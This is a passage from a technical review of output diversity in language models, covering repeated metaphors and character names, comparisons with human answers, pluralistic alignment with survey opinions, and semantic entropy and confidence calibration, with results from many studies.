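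The effective number of metaphors in the 750 new answers was 6.2, but 132 of those answers, all from five of the 15 models, gave several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, the river's share was 85.1% and the effective number was 1.9. The 6.2 figure might be more useful for estimating how many metaphors users will come across, while the 1.9 figure better describes what a model produces when it has to pick one.

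Time is also an unusually narrow subject. Of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues chose in advance, including love, silence and food, time had the lowest variety within each model. People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus. A model that keeps using this metaphor may have collapsed onto one answer, or it may be reproducing what people write.

In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues published a revised version of their paper. They now describe the weaver as a secondary cluster and state that answers to unrelated requests are not a matched baseline. They also softened their earlier conclusion that developers need to address the problem in training, which they had based on min-p's failure to remove most of the repetition. They still report a "pronounced" Hivemind effect in the abstract. In an appendix, they acknowledge that embeddings may miss some kinds of creative variation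 and that they did not measure quality. The revision describes the evidence more accurately, but it still has no similarity scores for human answers to compare with the models' scores.

### Does rewording the request help?

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether changing only the prompt could produce more variety. They compared "Write a metaphor about" a topic with five other wordings, on all 12 topics and 15 models. In one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else.

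All five wordings made the answers' embeddings more varied. With the poet prompt, the effective rank of the pooled answers nearly tripled, from 44 to 120. Longer answers can't explain this, since the prompt with the largest gain also produced the shortest answers. But when Claude Fable 5 sorted answers by idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that was not statistically significant.

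The most common idea did become less dominant, falling from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labeling model could classify. However, the share of answers it couldn't classify rose from 20% to around 40%. Those answers might contain new ideas or no clear idea, so the count of ideas is uncertain. With only twelve topics, the test could have missed a modest increase. The study also didn't measure whether the more startling metaphors were any good.

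Asking models for something unusual can just replace one common answer with another. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 44 models to name a fruit and then to name an unusual fruit. The models named four different fruits for the first request and twelve for the second, but 44% of the answers to the second were durian and another 34% were rambutan. Users who all add "be original" to their prompts may therefore still get the same answers as each other.

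### What a human baseline needs

In a matched comparison, people would answer the same requests as the models, with the same wording and length limits. The same method would then group both sets of answers, ideally with authorship hidden. Small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. When Parikh asked models to name a gemstone, 30% of answers were diamond, but when the request was for "a precious stone", 88% were.

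The tester also has to decide whether to compare fifty answers from one model with fifty from one person or with one each from fifty people. The fifty people are the relevant comparison for judging whether chatbots make a culture less varied, because a popular chatbot answers requests that many different people might otherwise have answered themselves.

Recruiting people online no longer guarantees human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three requests, suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, and decided not to use them as a baseline. Such contamination makes people look more like models than they are. Suppose 30% of people's answers and 85% of models' answers would compare time to a river. If models wrote 60% of the supposedly human answers, 63% of that set would make the comparison, hiding more than half of the real difference. Schaeffer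 and colleagues recommend using attention checks and verifying where each answer came from. Attention checks alone are a weak defense, since an attentive person can still paste in a chatbot's reply.

Answers collected before chatbots existed avoid this problem. Parikh used norms from around 2004, in which US undergraduates listed members of categories such as trees and vegetables, and compared the students' first responses with one-word answers from 105 models, each asked eight times. Because the answers are single words, a program can match them exactly, without embeddings or a judge.

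The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of 20 categories. One of the two exceptions was countries, where 66% of the students named their own. On average, the most common answer had a 69% share among models and 36% among students. Oak, for example, made up 95% of the trees that models named and 31% of the trees that students named first. The models also rarely gave some answers that were popular with students. For instance, 14% of students named orange as their first fruit, but models gave it only 3 times in 828 answers.

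On the 14 categories with complete human data, Parikh also counted each model once, using its most frequent answer. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. Using only the most frequent answer exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it removes the variation within each model, while a person's single answer is more like a random draw. The comparison of 69% with 36% is fairer in this respect because it pools all the answers.

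This is good evidence that models' answers are more alike than people's on simple naming tasks, though the comparison is imperfect because the students listed as many examples as they could, while the models gave only one. "Name a tree" also doesn't ask for creativity, and an oak is a reasonable answer. Parikh cites a study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett that used creativity tests and also found that models' answers were far more similar to one another than people's. Neither result shows how large the difference would be for the requests in Infinity-Chat.

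### Elara, Elias and the lighthouse

Readers have noticed that models often repeat character names, which are easier to count than ideas. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) examined 44,782 stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five given pictures or words in order. With an ordinary prompt, a model typically gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its named characters. The chance that two characters drawn from the same model's stories shared a name averaged 7.3%. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the top five names in all four languages.

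Leo was the most common name in both the French stories and the French birth register, but its share was much higher in the stories (16.6%) than in the register (0.7%). The register is only a rough baseline for fiction, because novelists don't name characters in proportion to births. The study has no matching set of stories written by people.

Telling models to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Forbidding each model from using its 20 most frequent names reduced the chance of a shared name to about 1.6%, averaged across 19 models, which is less than a quarter of the original rate. Some models began repeating new names, such as Hemlock for one Gemma model. Mozo Quesada and colleagues conclude that such lists displace repetition instead of removing it, but this understates the drop they measured. The clearer drawback was that the names became strange. In English, the share of characters with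 a name found in the US register fell from 52% to 20%.

In their alternative, the model writes the story with placeholders for the names, then proposes five sets of names with probabilities, as in verbalized sampling. A program chooses one set. This reduced the chance of a shared name by 89%. When the program also rejected names that had already become common, the reduction was 95%, and 44% of the English names were in the register. The procedure used 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

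More varied names don't necessarily make more varied stories. A milder version of the procedure, which made common names less likely instead of rejecting them, lowered the average embedding similarity between stories by only 0.013. Mozo Quesada and colleagues point out that even this drop doesn't show that the plots became more varied. Counting names is precise, but it measures only one way stories can repeat.

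Researchers can rarely trace a model's repeated choice to its source, but they have done so with a name. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Sil Hamilton and David Mimno, who traced a recurring story about a character named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Parikh also found an effect of post-training after asking versions of OLMo 3.1 32B to "pick a word". The base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 valid attempts. After supervised fine-tuning, "serendipity" was the most common answer, at 14%, but its share fell to 2% after later training.

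Training examples don't fully explain such favorites. "Serendipity" appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million examples used for that fine-tuning. Base models already ranked the 105 models' most common answer above its main competitors in 56% to 68% of Parikh's 96 categories. In those categories, post-training seems to have strengthened an existing preference.

### Are newer models more alike?

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered the 100 requests from Infinity-Chat once. It also took a standard psychological test of creativity, listing unusual uses for ten objects, such as a shoe or a hammer. The researchers divided the models into nine groups by release date and measured the embedding distance between models from different companies within each group.

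| Task | Average distance, earliest group | Average distance, latest group |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for objects | about 0.50 | below 0.40 |
| Infinity-Chat requests | about 0.34 | just above 0.32 |

Companies differ in how many models they release, so Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each group. The distance declined over time in every repetition, so the direction of the trend doesn't depend on which models represent a company. But every repetition used the same ten objects and the same 100 requests, so the result might not hold for other tasks. The decline on the Infinity-Chat requests, which are closer to what people actually ask for, is only about 4%.

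Some of the decline could come from format. In the object test, Patel and colleagues embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text, so lists of similar length and layout would score as more alike even if the uses differed. Parikh had this problem in a pilot study, where an embedding measure rated Ernie 4.5's content the most unusual of any model's, although its answers differed mainly in wordiness and formatting. When limited to one word, Ernie 4.5 was more conventional than most other models.

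Sampling one answer per request also can't distinguish between two kinds of change. The distance between two models' answers shrinks if their typical answers move closer together, but also if each model's answers vary less while its typical answer stays the same. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that repeated sampling would describe the models better. They also suggest that models are becoming less creative, but the data don't establish this. Two models could both produce more original uses for a hammer than their predecessors did and still produce the same uses as each other.

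Parikh compared one-word answers from successive models released by six companies. Later models gave more conventional answers overall, but the companies' recent releases also include more small, fast models. When Parikh compared only models of the same tier, the overall trend was weak and no longer statistically significant. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models had become more conventional, while several recent Claude models gave the most common answers less often than earlier ones.

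Schaeffer and colleagues found little change in how much individual models repeat themselves. Across their 15 mostly newer models, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, which is consistent with the original Hivemind result, though the two studies used different requests. Newer models have probably become more alike on some tasks, but the size of the change depends heavily on the task and the measure, and not every company's models show it.

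## Comparing a model's answers with those of a population

Opinion surveys record how often people gave each answer to the same question, which studies of creative writing usually don't. A tester can ask a model that question many times and measure how far its answer frequencies are from those in the survey. The result depends heavily on how the tester obtains the model's frequencies, and a close match is not always desirable.

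### Three forms of pluralism

Researchers call a model *pluralistic* if it reflects the variety of people's values and opinions. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to do this. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review by Wu and Bodhwani (2026), gives the example of a city deciding whether to expand its car-free streets. Half the residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

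- An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents the range of reasonable views, so it describes all three positions in one answer. The "Overton window" is political scientists' term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable.
- A *steerably pluralistic* model adopts a view on request. If the user asks it to put people with limited mobility first, its answer follows from that priority.
- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as the population does. Over many separate calls, it backs a broad expansion 50% of the time, exemptions 30% and no change 20%.

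Only distributional pluralism is directly a property of the sampled distribution. If a model gave the same overview of all three positions in 100 separate calls, its answers would have zero entropy, but it would still be fully Overton-pluralistic. Steerability is how answers change when the request changes, so it can't be measured from the answers to one prompt.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes much of the apparent loss of variety on open-ended questions after post-training to two changes. Post-trained models drop irrelevant and unhelpful content, and they write longer answers that each cover what several base-model samples would have said. A chatbot's answers may therefore resemble one another partly because each contains more views. This can't explain a loss of variety on survey questions, where the model has to pick one option.

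### Measuring range and steerability

To measure Overton pluralism, a tester needs a list of the views people hold. Coverage here is the share of those views that the model's answer includes. A model could raise its coverage by listing every imaginable position, so Wu and Bodhwani also measure the share of the answer's views that people support.

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage with 1,208 US participants, 60 questions and eight models, all now old. Participants wrote their own view, rated how well each model's answer represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers used the votes to group people by viewpoint, and counted a viewpoint as covered if its group gave the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. They found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that covered only the call for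 stricter laws, held by 61% of participants, and a mixed position, held by 5%, would score 2/6, or 0.33, if all viewpoints counted equally, and 0.66 if they were weighted by how many people hold them.

The eight models' unweighted scores averaged 0.39. Even the best answers from all eight combined would have covered only 0.69. Seven had weighted scores below 0.52, the score for satisfying only the largest group on every question. These scores measure whether people feel represented, which is a stricter test than whether the answer mentions their view. Coverage can also depend on what the user has told the model. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered fewer of a crowd's opinions once the user had revealed their own.

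*STEER-BENCH* (2025) tests steerability using 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit communities. The tester shows a model examples of one community's views, then checks whether it picks that community's answers to multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o wrote both the examples and the questions from real posts, so a high score partly reflects agreement with GPT-4o's reading of each community.

When survey data exist for a group, the tester can calculate how much closer steering brings the model's answers to the group's real answers. If the distance falls from 0.40 to 0.25, the improvement is 0.15. A change in the model's answers does not by itself show that steering worked, because the model may have moved toward a stereotype of the group.

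### Agreeing with the majority

Suppose a model answers the question about car-free streets with a broad expansion 95% of the time, exemptions 5% of the time, and never with no change. Its most common answer is also the population's, so a test of that alone would give it full marks. The total variation distance is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.95-0.50| + |0.05-0.30| + |0-0.20|\big) = 0.45$$

A model that chose among the three options uniformly at random would have a distance of only 0.17 from the residents' answers. A reported distance from survey answers therefore needs this uniform baseline for comparison.

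The missing third answer makes the KL divergence from the population to the model infinite. Many studies of opinions instead use the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which averages the KL divergences from each distribution to the midpoint between them and is always finite. It is 0.15 nats in this example. Some papers report its square root, here 0.39, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

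No single distance shows which opinions are missing from a model's answers. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people split 70/20/10 across three answers and the model splits 70/30/0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, even though the model never gives the answer that 10% of people chose.

### Three ways to obtain the model's distribution

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) tested how much the method of asking matters. They used 100 questions from US opinion surveys, with separate results for Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and white people, and 100 questions from international surveys whose answers differed widely between countries. To see whether models could predict tastes that are less openly political, they also used summaries of 235 books to ask 346 people how likely they were to read them.

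They steered the models toward each group in two ways. *Persona steering* tells the model to answer as a member of the group. *Few-shot steering* also gives it the group's real percentages on the five most similar questions. They then obtained the model's distribution by three methods:

- reading the token probabilities of the answer letters
- asking for a list of 30 simulated answers in one reply
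- asking the model to state the percentages

The table gives the total variation distance from the real answers, averaged over all three datasets and both kinds of steering. The paper reports no token probabilities for the Claude models.

| Model | Token probabilities | List of 30 answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
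| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude Opus | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Claude Haiku | – | 0.309 | 0.254 |

Giving every option an equal share would produce an error of 0.363, so the token probabilities were less accurate than an equal split. Much of GPT-4's error came from putting too much probability on too few options, since adjusting the temperature cut the error from 0.550 to 0.273. The same adjustment barely helped Llama 3, whose error was still 0.469.

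Every model was most accurate when it stated percentages, which is consistent with the gap between stating and sampling in the coin and dice tests. Lists did worse partly because of noise, since even 30 real draws from the correct distribution would have an average distance of 0.115. The model also produced each list in a single call rather than 30 separate ones.

Meister and colleagues also asked people to guess the percentages for the US surveys and the books. The average distance was 0.250 for people's guesses and 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages on the same material. The researchers don't find GPT-4's smaller distance reassuring, because people are known to be poor at guessing the opinions of the opposing party, and nobody would base a survey on such guesses.

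Persona steering also produced stereotypes. Models answering as Democrats chose "very likely" 25% of the time when asked about reading a book, while real Democrats chose it 12% of the time. Few-shot steering greatly reduced the exaggeration, but it requires survey data on similar questions.

### Separate answers from base and post-trained models

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, did make separate calls. They used 59 questions from a 2019 Pew survey about economic issues and simulated the US public and six groups, such as Protestants and people with high incomes. Models answered each question 100 times in their own words, without seeing the options, and another language model matched each answer to an option. The table shows the average total variation distance from the survey results, both for these sampled answers and for percentages the models stated. Giving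 every option an equal share would produce an average distance of 0.271.

| Model | Sampled, base | Sampled, post-trained | Stated, base | Stated, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | – | 0.142 |

Post-training made sampled answers much less representative, even though the researchers raised the temperature to 1.5 for the post-trained models, but it made stated percentages more accurate for two of the three pairs. Sorensen and colleagues had earlier found that post-training also made token probabilities less representative. It raised the Jensen–Shannon distance between Llama 2 13B and US survey answers from 0.37 to 0.53. That result would be weak evidence alone, because token probabilities did badly in Meister and colleagues'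 tests, but the sampled answers show the same effect.

Grief-Albert and colleagues conclude that base models suit tasks that need simulated people, while post-trained models suit those that need only an estimate of the percentages. Base models are only relatively good at simulating people, because by total variation distance their sampled answers were about as far from the real ones as if every option had received an equal share. They did better on the Wasserstein distance, which penalizes near misses less, so their errors tended to fall on neighboring options.

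The base models understated differences between groups, showing them at about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models exaggerated them to twice their real size. A post-trained model asked to answer as a Democrat and then as a Republican would therefore make the parties look much further apart than they are.

All these comparisons include some error in the human data and in the matching. The language model that sorted the answers agreed with a human on 74% of a sample of 200. Pew also publishes its results, so the model may have memorized some of the percentages it stated.

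### Training on survey percentages

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a Llama model with one billion parameters to reproduce survey percentages. The training questions came from OpinionQA, a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from US surveys. For each question, training moved the model's probability for each answer letter toward the share of respondents who chose that answer.

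The trained model's average Wasserstein distance was 0.13 on questions kept out of training, compared with 0.22 for the original model over the whole dataset. Changing only the original model's temperature, with one value for all questions, reduced its distance to 0.17. So more than half of the improvement could come from learning to spread probability more evenly, without learning anything about people's opinions.

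The same explanation may apply to Jo's test of transfer between topics. Jo trained the model on one of eight topics at a time and tested it on the others. The distance fell for all but one combination. Some of the largest improvements were on questions about trust in institutions after training on politics or COVID-19. Learning related opinions would explain these pairings, but a general loss of overconfidence would also reduce the distance on nearly every topic. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) tests generalization differently, by training a model on the answers of liberals, moderates and conservatives and checking whether it can also predict those of people who are very liberal or very conservative.

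Jo also trained the model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as naming something people read besides books. The model has to produce these answers itself, so Jo measured its distribution by generating 100 answers per question and grouping them by meaning. After training, the average total variation distance on new questions fell from about 0.74 to 0.67, and the share of questions on which none of the model's answers matched a human one fell from about 30% to 20%.

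As a side effect, training on opinions lowered accuracy on most topics in a general knowledge test, while training on *Family Feud* raised it. But the *Family Feud* model cut off about a third of its short stories early and told jokes without punchlines. Jo describes this as a loss of creative ability, though the model may instead have learned to stop after a few words because the game show answers are that short.

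Jo found no visible change in free-form answers after the training on opinions, even on prompts about the death penalty and universal healthcare. The model had learned to choose answer letters in better proportions, which is useful for predicting multiple-choice surveys. The experiment covered only one very small model, and it gives no evidence that people who discuss politics with such a model would encounter a more representative range of views.

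### Preferences among hundreds of options

Survey questions usually have four or five options, while someone choosing a destination or a product has hundreds. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight models to state how likely a traveler was to choose each of 300 US airports. They repeated each request up to 20 times at a temperature of 0.2 and ran similar tests with 300 restaurants and 300 household products.

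A single reply from Llama 3.3 70B gave positive probability to only 15 to 19 airports, depending on where the traveler started. Twenty replies together covered 32 to 43. The most likely airports changed little after the first few replies, but later replies kept adding unlikely ones. A few replies are therefore enough to find the top of a model's stated distribution but miss much of its tail.

The airports rated most likely differed between models. Huang and colleagues measured the overlap between lists of the five most likely airports, where 0 means nothing in common and 1 means the same five. Two replies from the same model had an average overlap of 0.72, but the 70- and 405-billion-parameter Llama models had an overlap of only 0.12. Those two models gave the same most likely destination for 30% of traveler profiles.

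| What changes | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|
| Adding a description of the traveler | 0.13 |
| The traveler's education | 0.26 |
| The traveler's age | 0.33 |
| Llama 70B to 405B | 0.36 |
| Llama 8B to 405B | 0.50 |

Switching between the two larger models changed the answer about as much as changing the traveler's age did, and the uncertainty intervals for the two effects overlap. Switching to or from the smallest model had a clearly larger effect.

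The study has no human data. Huang and colleagues argue that people often want such distributions for hypothetical situations where no real one exists, so consistency is all anyone can check. But a model can be consistently wrong, and when two models disagree this much, at most one can be close to the truth. For the airport task, researchers could test the models' answers against records of real trips.

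### Which population, and should a model match it?

Every distance in this section depends on the choice of target population. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target would be for a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT. It could be the model's users, the adults of one country or everyone in the world, and each would give a different score. A pollster predicting a vote has an obvious target population, but survey data can't determine which population to use for a general chatbot, so researchers can only report how close the model is to the population they name.

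Even when the population is named, comparing a model with the whole population can hide errors about groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two groups of equal size, one of which says yes 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' answers matches the overall 50/50 split, but its distance from each group is 0.6. Reporting results for smaller groups would reveal this error, but the smaller samples would add noise. Two random samples of 100 residents from the city with car-free streets would differ by about 0.08 on average by chance alone.

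A second objection is that proportional answers reproduce whatever people think. If 20% of a population held a hateful view, a perfectly matched model would express it in one answer in five. Sorensen and colleagues suggest allowing only reasonable views. This may well be the right policy, but the model's answers would then be at least 0.2 away from the population's, and someone would have to decide which views are reasonable. Proportional answers also favor the majority. A view held by 5% of people would be missing from 95% of answers, so a tool meant to help people deliberate might show it more often. Wu and Bodhwani recommend that researchers state whether they are estimating a population's opinions or intentionally changing the proportions.

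Random draws can also serve an individual badly. A resident who asked a perfectly matched model about car-free streets might hear the case for expansion one day and the case against it the next. If users come from the same population as the survey, the model's answer would match the user's view only 38% of the time ($0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2$), compared with 50% for a model that always gave the majority's answer. Distributional pluralism is therefore most useful for simulating surveys or groups of people. Someone who wants advice is usually better served by an overview of the main positions, perhaps with the percentage of people who hold each.

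### The reasons behind the percentages

Matching the percentages on each question doesn't show that a model captures which opinions people hold together. Suppose the same half of a population supports both a carbon tax and a ban on new oil wells. A model that splits 50/50 on each question matches both percentages. But if its answers to the two questions are independent, only 25% of its simulated people will support both policies, compared with 50% of the real ones.

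In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of failure using 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. They simulated ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, with a small model, Phi-3 Mini. In one method, they told the model which group to represent. In the other, they used versions of the model trained on posts from Reddit forums associated with each group.

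For 175 of the questions, the researchers calculated how strongly each pair of questions was related across the ten groups. For example, groups that care more about family might also show more respect for authority. They then measured how well these relationships in the simulated data correlated with those in the real data. Two random halves of the real data had a correlation of 0.999. The trained versions were closer than the prompted model to the real percentages for eight of the ten groups, but they reached a correlation of 0.09, compared with 0.16 for the prompted model.

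Larger models might do better. The test could only compare averages for ten groups, not the answers of individuals, because the model answered every question in a separate call, so no simulated person answered two questions. Williams and colleagues suggest having each simulated respondent complete the whole survey, with earlier answers kept in the prompt.

Even a model that reproduced every relationship between people's answers to different questions might give different reasons for those answers than people do. This may not matter to a pollster who only wants next month's percentages. But a company that uses simulated customers to find out why people dislike a product would also have to compare the model's explanations with those of real customers.

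## What disagreement among samples says about uncertainty

People can reasonably disagree on a survey question, but if a factual question has one right answer and a model gives four different answers, at least three are wrong. Disagreement among a model's answers can therefore be a sign of error even before anyone looks up the right answer. This sign is much less reliable when a question has several right answers or when the model keeps repeating the same mistake.

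### Semantic entropy

Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced *semantic entropy* in 2023 to measure how uncertain a model is about the meaning of its answer rather than its wording. McCabe and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Draw several answers to the same question, typically ten.
2. Put two answers in the same meaning class if each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other is false.
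3. Calculate the entropy of the classes.

Suppose a tester asks a model ten times when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. Four answers give 1932, in various wordings, three give 1930, two give 1931 and one gives 1928. Grouped by year, the answers have an entropy of 1.28 nats, or an effective number of 3.6 distinct answers. Grouping can create false disagreement if it requires each answer to entail the other. "It opened in March 1932" entails "It opened in 1932", but not the reverse, so the two would fall into different classes.

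Suppose the model answers "Sydney" all ten times when asked for the capital of Australia. The entropy is zero, as it would be for ten answers of "Canberra", so the method does not detect the mistake.

The calculation above uses the frequency of each class. A tester who can read token probabilities can instead add up the probabilities of the sampled answers $d$ in each class $s$:

$$\hat p(s) = \frac{\sum_{d \in s} p(d)}{\sum_d p(d)}$$

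Suppose three draws return "1932" with probability 0.3, "It opened in 1932" with 0.1 and "1930" with 0.1. Counting gives 1932 a share of two thirds and an entropy of 0.64 nats, while the formula gives it a share of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.50. The formula can mislead when an answer's probability is spread over many wordings. If one answer has a single wording with probability 0.5 and another has 500 wordings with probability 0.001 each, the two answers are equally likely. Counting gives them equal shares on average, but the formula gives the first nearly all the weight.

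### How well it finds errors

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues made semantic entropy widely known in a 2024 *Nature* paper. According to McCabe and colleagues, that paper found that both versions of semantic entropy tracked the rate of false answers in question answering. Researchers usually don't grade the sampled answers in tests of this kind. McCabe and colleagues, for example, drew a separate "best guess" at temperature 0.1 and checked whether entropy was higher when that guess was wrong.

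A detection score is the chance that a wrong answer ranks as more uncertain than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the tests by Pan and colleagues, ten-answer entropy scored 0.705 on average, with individual results ranging from 0.63 to 0.78 across four question sets and two ways of labeling errors. Someone who used this entropy to decide which answers to check would do better than chance but still miss many errors.

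Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, testing 46 uncertainty scores on three older models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. How well the scores worked depended heavily on the task. Most worked on short factual questions. The scores worked worst when the model had to rely only on a document it was given. In that task, a true statement counts as an error if the document doesn't support it, and a model can make such statements quite consistently.

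For Llama 2 13B, answer length was the best predictor of errors on the document task, with a detection score of 0.75. Errors appeared in 27% of the shortest fifth of answers and 85% of the longest fifth. Averaged over all tasks and models, answer length was among the seven best scores, but semantic entropy was not. The best methods for one task were rarely the best for another. With the model held fixed, rankings on different tasks had an average correlation of only 0.09 to 0.13. Newer models might behave differently, but a tester should check any such score on the task where it will be used.

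### Confidence calibration

Entropy can rank questions by risk, but it doesn't give the probability that an answer is right. One possible estimate of that probability is the share of samples that give the most common answer, which is 40% for the bridge and 100% for Sydney. A model has good *confidence calibration* if answers with a share of about 70% are right about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other share. Measuring this requires many questions with known answers, which the coin and dice tests of distributional calibration didn't need.

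A *reliability table* groups the questions by confidence. These are invented results for 100 questions:

| Share of samples | Questions | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40% | 20 | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| 40–60% | 20 | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| 60–80% | 20 | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| 80–100% | 40 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of questions $n_b$ in each group $b$:

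$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

The result here is 0.11. The model is overconfident in every row, with an average confidence of 68% and 57% of its answers right.

Confidences can have a low ECE and still not be useful. As Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbabilityBench*, reporting the overall rate for every case is perfectly calibrated. A model that attached a confidence of 57% to all 100 answers would have an ECE of zero, but its confidences wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The *Brier score* penalizes such uninformative confidences. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. It is about 0.215 for the model in the table and 0.245 for the constant 57%.

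Small samples also distort ECE. If a model is perfectly calibrated at 50% confidence, its accuracy on a group of 20 questions will still differ from 50% by an average of about 9 points by chance. Drawing too few answers per question makes a calibrated model look overconfident. When two answers are equally likely, the one that appears more often has an average share of 62% in ten draws and 56% in fifty.

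### Base models, post-training and reasoning

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of confidence with 50 samples per question. Its more than 650 tests covered trivia and mathematics, with models from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. The models answered in a few words, in a full sentence or after step-by-step reasoning.

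Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size. This is surprising because nobody trained them to estimate how often they are right. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that training corrects poor calibration because doing so is an easy way to reduce the loss. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% on a set of questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 60% on every question would reduce the average loss by about 0.02 nats per question. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the loss. They assume, plausibly, that pretraining makes these adjustments.

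To make such an adjustment, the model must be able to predict how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first token, which is harder when the answer depends on a long calculation. Base models that reasoned step by step were indeed poorly calibrated on mathematics, but they were underconfident. On school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even though it made up well under 100% of the samples.

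Post-trained models were often overconfident. In a comparison of three related Mistral models, the base model and the one with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one that also had DPO. This may be because supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, while DPO doesn't. The chat format might also contribute to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested post-trained models only in that format, so they could not separate its effect from that of training.

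If a chatbot gives the same answer in 80% of samples, that answer does not necessarily have an 80% chance of being right. Before using the share as that probability, a tester has to measure how often answers given about that often are right on similar questions, with the same model and prompt.

### Not knowing, or many right answers

The prompt "Name one component of the fire triangle" has three right answers: heat, fuel and oxygen. If a model gives each one a third of the time, its answers have an entropy of 1.10 nats. The entropy is the same when a model doesn't know what year a bridge opened and divides its answers equally among three years. Researchers call variation among right answers *aleatoric uncertainty* and uncertainty from a lack of knowledge *epistemic uncertainty*.

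Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, separate the two with a target distribution $p^*$ over right answers. If $p$ is the model's distribution, its average surprise at answers drawn from the target is

$$-\sum_i p^*_i \ln p_i = H(p^*) + D(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

The entropy $H(p^*)$ is the aleatoric part and the divergence $D$ is the epistemic part. Tomov and colleagues used how often Wikipedia mentions each element of the fire triangle to estimate a target of 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. The model that gives each element as its answer a third of the time has a divergence of only 0.004 nats from this target. For the bridge question, the target puts all the probability on one year, so a model that gives that year a third of the time has a divergence of 1.10 nats.

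No formula that uses only the model's output distribution can tell these cases apart. The distribution's divergence from the target is zero if the two are identical, but at least $\ln K$ if the only right answer is the one to which the model assigns the lowest probability among $K$ answers. Drawing more answers doesn't help, because samples from the model give no information about the target.

If a question has only one right answer, high entropy guarantees a problem, because no answer, including the right one, has a high probability. Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee that depends on how good the model usually is. Suppose the right answer has an average surprise of 0.5 nats, and 60% of questions have an entropy below about 0.2. On those questions, the model's favorite answer has a probability of at least 95%, so whenever it is wrong, the right answer has a surprise of at least 3.0. At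 most 28% of these favorite answers can be wrong, because otherwise the average surprise would exceed 0.5. But the entropy doesn't show which ones are like the Sydney example.

Tomov and colleagues tested several scores on six models. The table shows how well each score ranked questions by epistemic uncertainty. Each entry is the range across the models, and 0.5 is chance. TriviaQA questions have one right answer, while most questions in the other two sets have several.

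| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
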